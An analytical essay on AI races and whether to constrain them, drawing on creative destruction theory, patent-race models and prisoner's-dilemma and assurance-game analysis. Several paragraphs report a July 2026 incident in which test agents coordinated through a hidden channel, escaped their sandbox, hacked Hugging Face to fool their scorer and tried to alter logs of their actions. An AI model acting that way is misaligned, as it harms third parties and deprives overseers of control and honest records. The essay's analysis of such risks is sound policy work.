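# Should competition in the development of dangerous AI be constrained?

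## What is an AI race, and what would it mean to constrain it?

An AI race is competition in which AI developers gain from reaching a capability before their rivals, and so have reason to hurry. This pressure is weak in most businesses. A bakery that opens second on a street can still do well with better bread, and its owner has little to gain by skipping an oven check to open a week sooner. But many people in the AI industry think that coming first will matter a great deal. The competitors include a small group of frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

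Some of those companies' leaders also warn that the technology could cause a catastrophe, meaning very large and possibly irreversible harm, up to human extinction. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that on September 12, 2026, leaders of the four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. The dispute is over whether governments, or the companies themselves, should limit the competition, and how.

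### Who is racing, and for what

The developers with the most resources are American. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* names five: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; the AI labs at Google and Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI. An investor's essay from July 2026, *The Warring States Period Frontier Labs Edition*, adds four Chinese companies and France's Mistral, bringing the total to ten developers working at scale.

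Their ranking changes from month to month. In August, a fund manager quoted in Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) thought that SpaceX and Meta had still not caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. In October, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. According to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026), it overtook models from Meta and two other Chinese companies, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, on a widely used index of model performance. Kimi scored 55 on that index, compared with 58 for Anthropic's best model and 53 for the best from OpenAI and Google (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The index covers only models that outsiders can use, and the leading American companies hold stronger ones back, so the companies are probably less evenly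 matched than they appear on the index.

The most obvious prize in the AI race is revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports, from the company's filing for a stock market listing, that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times its revenue in the same quarter a year earlier. The filing also lists about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing power and infrastructure. AI companies spend their revenue on computing power, or compute, and they need compute to earn more revenue. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Supply is tight enough that Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month.

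The companies also compete for researchers, and Meta has hired some away from rivals with pay on the scale of professional athletes'. They compete to be first as well, though the value of being first depends on how long a lead lasts, which nobody yet knows. *The Warring States Period Frontier Labs Edition* sketches two futures. In one, the lead keeps rotating, and whoever holds it charges premium prices for a while. In the other, one company's AI becomes good enough at AI research to put its owner increasingly far ahead, and money and talent then gather around that company. The word "race" fits the second future best, because a company that comes second there could lose nearly everything, rather than just missing a few good quarters.

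Rivalry between states differs from rivalry between companies in its aims and in how it can be restrained. Companies want customers, staff and investment, while governments want military and economic strength and don't want to depend on a foreign power for such an important technology. The United States can pass a law that binds both OpenAI and Anthropic and enforce it in court, but no court can enforce limits on both the United States and China. The two rivalries still affect each other, because a limit on American companies may help Chinese ones. David Sacks, a former Trump official and a prominent voice in Silicon Valley, raised that objection on the day of the September endorsements. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts part of it, writing that America's lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. The size of that lead and how much it should count are separate questions.

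### The risks in dispute

Most people agree that AI can do some harm, but they disagree about how likely the worst harms are and whether competition makes them more likely. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. The argument over racing is mostly about three specific risks from the report.

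Two of the three risks are forms of malicious use. In a cyberattack, criminals or states use AI to break into computer systems, and companies' own security analyses show that this already happens. Biological misuse means using AI to help make a weapon such as an engineered pathogen. The evidence for this risk is more indirect. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. The third risk, loss of control, is a malfunction in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot readily stop them. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" that applies to all three risks. Because capabilities grow quickly and evidence of risk arrives slowly, a government may lock in a bad rule if it acts early, or act too late if it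 waits for proof.

An incident in July 2026 influenced the debate more than any report did. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The AI agents in the test (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using software tools) were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they used an internal store of software packages as a message board, found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's request and identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI did not link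 its agents to the break-in until July 20, about a week after the attack peaked.

The damage was small. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, wrote that observers still called it the first real case of lost control. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, disagreed. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the system had "not gone rogue" but had cheated to complete a task it was given. He spoke in July, a month before the investigators described the message board and the agents' efforts to alter records of their own actions. Those findings make his view harder to defend but don't refute it, since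 the agents were still cheating on a test. OpenAI itself adopted the phrase "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the incident as one of two reasons to call for a slower pace, because he worried about a later swarm of agents that would be just as badly behaved and far more capable.

A forecast of catastrophe combines a guess about how likely anyone is to build a sufficiently advanced AI system in a given period with a guess about the conditional catastrophe risk, which is the probability that such a system causes a catastrophe if someone builds it. People who seem to disagree about one often actually disagree about the other. If the first probability is 50% and the second is 10%, the overall risk is 5%. Slowing development lowers the first probability for that period, and safety work lowers the second.

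### The basic concepts

A developer has limited money, staff, computing power and time, and can use them to advance faster or to make a system safer. This choice is called the speed-safety trade-off. After the July incident, OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training runs and put more computing power into monitoring its agents' written reasoning. It could have used that time and computing power to develop its next model. The trade-off has limits, because a model that cheats on its tasks is also a worse product, so some safety work earns back what it costs.

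An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who takes it. For example, Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators because of a test that another company was running for its own purposes. Externalities matter more as the stakes rise, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose that skipping a month of testing would save a developer $100 million but add a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would cost the world $500 billion. The expected cost to the world is $500 million, five times what the developer would save, so the testing is well worth doing. But if the developer would lose only $10 billion in the accident, its own expected cost is $10 million, and it can expect to gain $90 million by skipping the tests.

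Externalities could tempt even a developer with no rivals. Rivals add another problem, which two simple models describe. Both come from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. In each model, two developers can either race or hold back. The numbers below rank the four possible outcomes for one developer, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The other developer's ranking is the same with the roles reversed.

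| This developer | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Holds back | Races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does (it gets 4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). Both therefore race and get 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither raced. A promise to hold back is unreliable, since each side gains by breaking it. In an assurance game, the top two outcomes swap places. Each developer now prefers restraint if the other is restrained, perhaps because it fears an accident more than it wants to win alone, but it still prefers to race if the other races. The obstacle is then trust, and if each can check that the other is holding back, neither has a reason to cheat. Much of the later argument depends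 on which game the real developers are playing, and they may not all be playing the same one.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then help to build the next ones. Suppose a company needs twelve months to build a model, and each new model does enough of the research to halve the time its successor takes. The first four models would then take 22.5 months instead of four years. The halving may not continue, because experiments still need chips and time. Amodei writes that the process has begun and has sped up progress sharply since about the summer of 2026. One of Epoch AI's measures gives some support to this claim, as the value of the work that OpenAI's researchers get from coding agents has been doubling roughly every month. But a researcher who uses twice as much AI does not necessarily make discoveries twice as fast.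 The process matters in a race because a small lead could grow into a large one, and because the people in charge would have less time to notice a fault in one model before it helped to build another.

### What a constraint can act on

"Constraining competition" can mean at least five things, and a person may sensibly favour one and oppose another.

- The number of competitors. A government could license only a few developers, or merge their work into one joint project. Two companies can still race each other hard, so a smaller field is not necessarily a slower one.
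- Their speed. A rule could require a waiting period between one model and a much stronger successor, or limit how large each step may be.
- Their inputs, such as advanced chips, electricity and data centres. Inspectors can count chips more easily than ideas. But the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a limit on those five alone would leave much of the supply open to others.
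- The release of products. Regulators could demand tests before a model goes on sale, as they do for medicines. Such a rule would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.
- The size of the winner's prize. A tax on exceptional profits, or an agreement to share the benefits of a breakthrough, would weaken the reason to hurry and leave each company free to set its own speed.

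It also matters who imposes the limit. A company can restrain itself alone, at the risk of falling behind. Several companies can agree to slow down together, but antitrust law (called competition law outside the United States) forbids competitors to agree to limit competition. A government can bind the companies in its territory, and a treaty can bind governments.

Pausing and pacing are often confused. A pause halts the training of more capable models for a period, as when every frontier developer stops for a year. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. For example, developers might keep training but wait for outside evaluators to check one model before starting on a much stronger one. The leaders who spoke up in September 2026 endorsed pacing, and Amodei states outright that it does not mean halting training. Senator Bernie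 Sanders wants a forced pause, and would make the most advanced AI illegal. In practice, pacing can become a pause if the evaluators take a year over their checks or never approve the model.

### Two intuitions about rivalry

Many people already believe that rivalry drives progress. The economic theory of creative destruction develops this belief, holding that economies grow through innovations that displace older products, firms and jobs. Much in the AI market encourages it. Moonshot priced its October model at half the rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, and its customers kept that money. A company with no challengers would have had less reason to cut prices or to improve its models so quickly. Competition might even favour caution, if customers prefer the developer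 they trust. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says that Anthropic has tried to start one.

It is just as easy to believe the opposite, that rivalry drives recklessness. A developer that spends three more months on testing may lose customers, researchers and perhaps first place to one that does not. Its managers know this, and they know that their rivals' managers are thinking the same way. Each developer may then cut testing short, even if its managers think the testing is necessary, and the people who would suffer from an accident have no say in either company's decision.

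## What does the theory of creative destruction imply for a dangerous technology?

A well-developed theory supports the belief that rivalry drives progress. Economists have spent more than eighty years working out how new products displace old ones and why economies grow as a result, and two of them won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for a mathematical version of the theory. It gives strong reasons to keep a market open to newcomers, but no reason to think that a free market innovates at the right speed. In the theory's standard form, the worst an innovation can do is put older firms out of business.

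### From Schumpeter to the Nobel prize

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter made the phrase "creative destruction" famous in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1950, first published in 1942). He thought his colleagues were studying the wrong kind of competition. They asked whether firms selling similar things would undercut one another's prices. He thought competition from a new product or technology mattered far more, because it threatens a firm's existence and not just its profit margin. In his example, small shopkeepers have more to fear from the supermarket than from another small shop. The threat of such competition is often enough to make a firm try to improve, even when it is alone in its field.

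Schumpeter also warned against judging this process at a single moment, because its effects take decades to appear. A company that charges high prices or holds back output may be protecting a long-term investment that it would not otherwise have made. He compared such restrictions to the brakes on a car, which let people drive faster than they otherwise could. The historian Thomas McCraw, who reprinted the comparison with a commentary in *Joseph Schumpeter on Competition* (2008), points out that Schumpeter cared much more about innovation than about the size of firms, and that he avoided recommending policies. Schumpeter also wrote that his argument was not a case against state regulation, though he doubted that every government agency could regulate well. People who cite him to oppose any limit on AI companies go further than he did.

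The 2025 prize went to Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, and to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who built the mathematical model. Mokyr's work explains why growth is so recent. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) describes how incomes in Britain and Sweden barely rose between the early fourteenth and the early eighteenth century, even though the printing press arrived in that time. Over the past 200 years they have grown by about 1.5% a year, enough to double in a little under fifty years. Mokyr argues that growth took hold partly because inventors came to understand why their inventions worked, and so could improve them. Another part of his explanation is political, that people who stood to lose from new technology became less able to block it.

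The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2025) uses this history to warn that established companies and interest groups will block innovation unless societies manage the conflicts that creative destruction causes. Anyone who wants to limit competition in AI has to answer that warning, since leading companies could use the limit to keep challengers out.

### How the model works

Aghion and Howitt first set out the theory's mathematics in a 1990 working paper, *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*, and published the final version in 1992. In a simplified form of the model, one company at a time sells the best product while others pay researchers to invent a better one.

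Each innovation multiplies productivity by a factor γ (gamma), which is greater than 1. If γ is 1.1, each innovation is a 10% improvement on the one before. Innovations come at random times, and more researchers make them come more often. If n people do research, and each produces λ (lambda) innovations a year on average, then λn innovations arrive each year. With 1,000 researchers and a λ of 0.0002, for example, λn is 0.2, or one innovation every five years. The economy's average growth rate is then

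growth = λn × ln γ

where ln γ, the natural logarithm of γ, converts a sudden jump into the equivalent steady growth. For γ = 1.1 it is about 0.095, so the economy grows by 0.2 × 0.095, or 1.9% a year.

The company that makes an innovation can patent it and charge more than the product costs to make. A patent keeps out copies but does not keep out something better, so the profit lasts only until the next innovation. If the profit is π (pi) a year and the interest rate is r, the innovation is worth

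value = π / (r + λn)

to the company that owns it. The risk of being overtaken reduces the value in the same way as a higher interest rate would. At an interest rate of 5%, a profit of $100 million a year would be worth $2 billion if it lasted for ever. With a new innovation every five years on average, it is worth 100 / (0.05 + 0.2), or $400 million.

Companies hire researchers until the expected reward from one more equals the wage. But every extra researcher also shortens the next winner's time in the lead. If the total amount of research doubled, the same $100 million a year would be worth only about $222 million. The level of research at which hiring stops sets the pace of growth. The economy as a whole can look steady even though more than 10% of American companies close every year and about as many open.

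### Too little research, or too much

A free market does not necessarily produce the amount of research that is best for the economy. It may produce too little because of knowledge spillovers, the benefits that one company's discovery gives to later inventors. Each new product builds on the last, so a discovery stays useful long after its owner has lost the market, but the owner earns nothing from that later use.

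The opposite error comes from business stealing, the economists' name for profit that a new product takes from an old one. Suppose the leading company earns $100 million a year and a rival overtakes it with a product that is 10% better and earns $110 million. With the same interest rate and pace of innovation as before, the rival can expect its innovation to be worth $440 million. But $100 million of its yearly profit is taken from the old leader, so the economy gains only $10 million a year at first. Because later innovations build on that gain, it grows by 2% a year on average and is worth $10 million / (0.05 − 0.02), or $333 million. The rival would therefore profit from a research project that cost $400 million, even though the project would cost more than the economy gained from it.

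A bigger improvement reverses the result. If each innovation is 20% better than the last, the company's reward rises only to $480 million, while the gain to the economy is worth 20 / (0.05 − 0.04), or $2 billion. A project costing $600 million would then be well worth doing, and no company would pay for it. (These sums leave out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, which would make the case for research stronger in both examples.)

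Aghion and Howitt concluded in 1990 that free markets tend towards "too much growth", though this is partly offset because companies choose innovations that are too small. The Nobel Prize essay is more neutral, and notes that whether growth is too fast or too slow varies between markets and over time. The leading theory of innovation therefore doesn't support the claim that faster innovation is always better. This holds even without adding danger to the model, since the waste in the 10% example comes entirely from companies spending money to take each other's customers.

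### How rivals affect the speed of innovation

Schumpeter, who respected big business, left open the separate question of whether competition makes companies innovate faster. The American economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic argument that it does. His *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compared what a monopolist and an outsider would each gain by inventing a cheaper production method. If the monopolist already earns $80 million a year and the invention would raise this to $100 million, the monopolist gains $20 million, while an outsider who starts from nothing could gain the full $100 million. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect, because the profit from its invention partly replaces profit it already had.

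Arrow assumed a monopolist whom nobody could challenge, and he considered a leader that rivals can overtake closer to competition. Rivals can overtake today's frontier AI developers, so the effect Arrow described would be much stronger if a government merged them into a single project and shut out everyone else. The effect also depends on what the company invents. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have more reason than a competitor to develop a higher-quality product that sells alongside its old one. A stronger AI model is more like that kind of product than like the cheaper production method Arrow analyzed, so his argument gives only limited guidance on AI.

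Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models several companies competing for the same prize. Each company's spending gives it a chance of finishing in any given year, and the first to finish takes everything. Suppose three companies would each take ten years on average if working alone. Each then has a rate of 0.1 successes a year, so their combined rate is 0.3 and the first success comes after about 3.3 years on average. If three more companies join, each has a smaller chance of winning and may spend less. Even if this lowers each company's rate to 0.08, the combined rate rises to 0.48 and the average wait falls to about 2.1 years.

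More rivals bring the innovation sooner, but they also waste money. Each company spends more than would be best for the group, because it considers how spending improves its own chance of winning and ignores how it reduces its rivals' chances. Too many companies also enter the race, and they may keep entering until no expected profit remains. Wasted money is the only loss in Loury's patent race, but models of AI races add a danger that grows as companies rush.

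In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) found evidence in company data that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. An earlier version by Aghion and colleagues (2002) used the patents that British companies had sought in the United States. They explain the pattern by how close the companies are to each other. When two companies are level, fierce competition leaves both with small profits, so each has a strong reason to pull ahead. A company that is far behind has less reason to try, because fierce competition would also shrink the profit it could make by catching up.

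The leading AI developers appear to be closely matched, judging by the similar scores of their best public models. If the explanation carries over to AI, more competition between them would push them to innovate faster. A government that wants faster progress should welcome this, but one that fears AI is moving too fast to be safe should worry. The study cannot settle which government is right, because it measured innovation but not the safety of the new products.

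### When an innovation can end the economy

Suppose γ is again 1.1 and one innovation arrives every five years, so the economy grows about 1.9% a year. Over 50 years, ten innovations make it about 2.6 times as productive. If each innovation also carries a 0.5% chance of ending the economy, the chance that it ends within the 50 years is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%.

The standard model of creative destruction has no term for catastrophe. In it, failed research wastes wages, a successful innovation always raises productivity, and "destruction" means that an older product loses its value. The next inventor can always build on what came before. If the model includes a catastrophe, one bad innovation can wipe out the gains from all the good ones, including future ones. How much risk the extra growth is worth depends on how people value survival against higher incomes.

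The example also shows that taking the same dangerous steps more slowly only postpones the risk. If innovations came twice as often, growth would double to 3.8% a year and the risk over 50 years would rise to about 9.5%. But the economy would reach the tenth innovation in 25 years instead of 50, with the same 5% risk as before. A slower pace makes each step safer if people use the extra time to reduce the danger. If an extra year of testing for each innovation halved its risk to 0.25%, ten innovations would take 60 years and carry a total risk of about 2.5%, while growth would fall to 1.6% a year. The argument for slowing down AI therefore depends heavily on whether safety work can make good use of the time.

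A company in this example has little financial reason to pay for that work, because most of the loss would fall on other people. Its innovation is worth $440 million to it, so a 0.5% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $2.2 million. For an economy that produces $100 trillion a year, the same chance of losing one year's output is an expected loss of $500 billion.

The standard model also keeps λ fixed and draws researchers from a limited workforce. If AI systems do more of the research, as they would under recursive self-improvement, the number of effective researchers can grow with computing power, and the time between innovations can shrink. In the model this would be purely a gain, even though faster innovation leaves less time to catch faults.

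Most discussions of AI as creative destruction focus on its ordinary harms. Zeytoon-Nejad's *AI and the Economy* (2026) treats AI as the latest in a series of waves that includes mechanisation and electrification, and the economic question as how its gains and losses will be shared. *The 2025 Nobel Prize in Economics* (2025), from the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, uses the prize to answer fears about AI, which it describes in terms of lost jobs and displaced industries. In *Has Creative Destruction become more Destructive*, the economist John Komlos is more pessimistic. He conjectures that recent innovations destroy more relative to what they create, because many new products are close substitutes for the ones they replace. He says this needs further research, and it too concerns products losing their value. All three works raise worthwhile questions, but they assume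 that the economy will survive.

### The case for open rivalry

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues against restricting AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay for his firm, a16z. He says that a company that owns a valuable technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible, and that competition forces it to keep cutting the price, so its customers get most of the benefit. The price cuts of 2026 fit this prediction well.

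Andreessen argues against regulation using a distinction from the history of Prohibition in the United States. "Baptists" sincerely wanted alcohol banned for the good of society, and "bootleggers" wanted it banned because they could profit from the ban. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed a law meant to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and by his account the same banks are now much larger. He expects AI rules to end the same way, with a few approved companies sheltered from competition.

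He does accept one of the risks, that AI will help bad people do bad things. But he argues that hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes, and that defenders can use AI too. He thinks a ban could not work anyway, because AI consists of mathematics and code that anyone can copy, and stopping it would mean monitoring every computer in the world. He also thinks China would gain from Western restraint.

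Aghion's research supports part of this. Boris Grozovsky, writing for the investment site Oninvest, summarises Aghion's work on France as showing that regulation favours companies already in the market and that heavier regulation means less innovation. One likely reason is that many regulatory costs are fixed. A $20 million safety review would take about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue for a single quarter but could use up all the money a new company has raised. According to the Stockholm School of Economics, the 2025 laureates have also warned that innovation can slow if a few firms dominate.

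Arrow gives another argument for having many developers. At the start of a difficult research programme, nobody knows which approach will work, so it makes sense to try many and drop the worst as evidence comes in. This could apply to safety research as well. If the only licensed developer had the wrong idea about how to control its models, nobody else could show that a different method worked better. However, Arrow added that each next step should draw on everything all the projects have learned, and that companies in a free market do not share information so openly. Rival AI developers have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret, which removes some of the benefit of having many developers.

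These arguments make a strong case against rules that keep newcomers out, but a weaker case against limits in general. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would burden the leaders and exempt most newcomers, so the risk of protecting incumbents depends on how a government designs the rule. Andreessen's test for bootleggers also applies to him, because his firm invests in AI companies and would lose money if regulation slowed them down.

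Andreessen spends less effort on catastrophe, which he dismisses as a "category error". AI is not alive and has no goals, he writes, so it is no more likely to turn on people than a toaster is. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes that argument hard to accept. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems because they were trying to get a good score on a test. The attack shows that a system can escape its owner's control without being alive or malicious, though it does not show that AI could cause human extinction. Andreessen's complaint that predictions of catastrophe are hard to test is stronger, but predictions that no catastrophe will happen are also hard to test.

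Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, replied to this way of thinking in Diplomatic Courier's *Are we ready for AI creative destruction?* (2024). He quotes Andreessen as an example of technologists who see only benefits where Schumpeter also saw pain and danger. Acemoglu agrees that constant resistance to new technology leads to stagnation. But he sees destruction as a harm that comes with progress and that societies can often reduce, and he sees no reason to celebrate it.

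He offers three principles for doing so. Governments should plan from the start to help the people who lose out. They should also avoid assuming that a particular kind of disruption is inevitable. Companies could design AI to make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and public policy can encourage this, much as subsidies have encouraged innovation in renewable energy. The third principle is caution about disrupting social arrangements that nobody fully understands. He writes that Facebook and similar companies did not intend to spread extremism and addiction, but they moved fast and expected to be forgiven later.

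The laureates are closer to Acemoglu than to Andreessen on the ordinary costs, since the Nobel Prize essay draws from their work the lesson that governments should protect workers while letting old jobs disappear. Acemoglu's reply is persuasive for these costs but less complete for catastrophe, because retraining and welfare payments help people after a loss and require a functioning society. Only his principle of caution applies to irreparable harm, and he does not say how much caution is enough.

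### Learning by trial and error

Defenders of open markets can still reply that nobody can predict which products will do harm. On this view, companies should try things, and customers, courts and competitors should punish the mistakes. Mokyr holds a moderate version of this view. He argues that a technology's harmful side effects sometimes start a search for solutions, so that technological development corrects itself. The Nobel Prize essay adds that this often requires well-designed policy, and mentions climate change and antibiotic resistance.

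Restaurants show why the argument often works. If a restaurant serves bad oysters, some customers fall ill, they can usually work out which restaurant was responsible, and it loses business or closes. The rest of the city is unharmed, and other restaurants take more care with their oysters. Learning this way requires failures that are bounded (each does limited damage), attributable (people can trace the harm to its cause and to whoever is responsible) and survivable (enough people and institutions remain to use the lesson).

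In the nineteenth century, the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands. He could not explain why washing helped, and other doctors might have accepted his advice sooner if he could have proved that bacteria were to blame. AI developers can similarly see that a model has cheated but not know what in its training led it to cheat, and so not know how to prevent the next case.

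The harms that people fear from AI meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Harm from AI | Bounded? | Attributable? | Survivable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers or faulty code | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| A break-in by runaway agents, as in July 2026 | It was in that case | Yes, after an investigation | Yes |
| Cyberattacks by criminals using AI | Usually, unless they disable essential services | Often not | Usually |
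| Gradual damage to jobs or public debate | No | Only partly | Yes |
| An engineered pathogen | No, if it spreads easily | Perhaps not | Uncertain in the worst case |
| Permanent loss of control over advanced AI | No | Perhaps too late | Perhaps not |

Markets can deal with most wrong answers and faulty code. A customer who gets bad results can switch to another model the same day, so the developer has a reason to improve. Requiring a government licence for every chatbot would prevent much of this improvement and add little safety.

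Market pressure is less effective against cyberattacks, because the victim is often not the developer's customer. A hospital that loses its records to a criminal cannot punish the developer by switching to another chatbot, and may never learn which model the criminal used. Liability law could restore some of the pressure if investigators could trace the attack. It would work less well for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and criminals can keep using them after it releases a safer version.

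Trial and error offers very little protection against an engineered pathogen or a permanent loss of control. A pathogen spreads to people who had nothing to do with the mistake, and a bankrupt developer could pay for only a tiny part of the damage. In the worst cases, better companies may never get the chance to replace the careless one. Schumpeter's advice to judge capitalism over decades or centuries does not help here, because it only works if the process continues that long.

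The optimists' best reply is that small failures usually come before large ones, so developers could learn from the small ones in time to prevent a catastrophe. The July attack gives this some support, since it did little damage and made OpenAI more careful. But the agents involved also tried to alter the records of their actions. A model that was better at hiding its mistakes would produce fewer visible warnings without being any less dangerous.

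Even clear warnings help only if developers have time to act on them. The investigators published their findings about a month after the attack, which is quick for most industries. A harder case might take six months. If developers replaced their models every three months, two newer generations would be in use before anyone could apply the lesson.

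## Why would developers race towards something they think could be catastrophic?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he would probably advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote the exchange to introduce the puzzle of why each developer may have a reason to race even if it would prefer that nobody did. Economists and AI researchers have tried to solve this puzzle with game theory, and both the reason for racing and the remedy differ from one model to another.

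### The same race as two different games

A made-up example shows how the choice to race can depend on how much a developer would lose in a catastrophe. Two developers each decide whether to race or wait. The winner gets a prize worth 100, racing costs 10, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. If one or both race, the risk of catastrophe is 30%. A catastrophe destroys the prize and also costs each developer either 100 or 1,000, whoever caused it. The table gives the average result for one developer.

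| What happens | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 30 | −240 |
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −5 | −275 |
| It waits while its rival races | −30 | −300 |

If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a developer that races alone has a 70% chance of winning the prize, a chance worth 70 on average. It also loses 30 on average to catastrophe and spends 10 on racing, which leaves it with 30. Racing is better than waiting whether the rival waits (30 against 0) or races (−5 against −30). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers race and lose 5 each, though both would have had 0 if they had waited.

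If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, the same race is an assurance game. A developer whose rival waits would lose 240 by racing, so it waits too. But a developer whose rival races does slightly better by racing (−275 against −300), so both can end up in a race that neither wants.

The situation switches from one game to the other when the cost of a catastrophe passes 200. At a cost of 1,000, a conditional catastrophe risk of just over 8% would be enough for the switch. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's blog post from August 2026, uses this kind of reasoning against the common claim that AI developers are trapped. It notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by another group of researchers, similarly concludes that self-interest alone can sometimes give countries reason to favour a moratorium.

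The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, proof that the rival is waiting does not help, because a developer gains 30 by racing against a rival that waits. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance with a fine of more than 30 for racing. In the assurance game, each developer only needs enough confidence that the other will wait. If a catastrophe costs 1,000, waiting is better once a developer thinks there is about a one in ten chance that its rival will wait too. If it costs 250, the chance has to be above 62%, so inspections that build confidence matter much more in that case.

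Developers who believed the figures in the right-hand column would stop even if they saw only a small chance that their rivals would stop too. Those who are racing may think a catastrophe is less likely or less severe than those figures, or be almost certain that their rivals will race. They may also think their rivals are more dangerous than themselves.

### A cost that cancels out

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Tan, a finance researcher, considers two states competing to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people can. One of them will lead and the other will follow. Their payoffs are

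leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

where V is the value of the prize, S is the share of it that goes to second place, π is the probability that the AI is safe, D is the cost of a catastrophe to each side and I is the cost of deploying.

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same on both lines, so it cancels when either side compares leading with following, however large D is. In both columns of the example above, racing alone is exactly 60 better than waiting while the rival races. Leading is therefore better than following if V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π).

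Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes that are big enough for each side to prefer deploying to letting the other deploy, but too small to make deployment worthwhile given the risk of catastrophe. With a 70% chance of safety, a deployment cost of 10, a catastrophe that costs 1,000 and nothing for second place, the region runs from about 14 to about 443. With a prize of 100, which is well inside the region, each side loses an average of 240 if it deploys and 300 if it lets the other deploy, so it would rather deploy.

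The comparison leaves out the option of neither side deploying. If both sides can wait, the race in the right-hand column is an assurance game, and both can choose 0. Tan explains why a developer might not quit a race on its own, but doesn't show that rivals cannot quit together. Tan still concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. That is a good objection to relying on promises in a prisoner's dilemma, but a weaker one in an assurance game.

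The same gap affects Tan's prediction about "warning shots", limited disasters that alert people to a larger danger. If D cancels out, discovering that D is larger changes nothing. But raising D from 100 to 1,000 in the example turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The leaders who endorsed pacing two months after the attack on Hugging Face behaved more like players in an assurance game, although endorsing a slower pace requires them to give up much less than adopting one.

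Tan offers two ways to avoid the race. One is to make second place more valuable. If the winner in the example got 55 of the prize and the runner-up got 45, each developer would do better by waiting whatever its rival did, so neither would need to trust the other. This holds for both of the values the example uses for the harm from a catastrophe.

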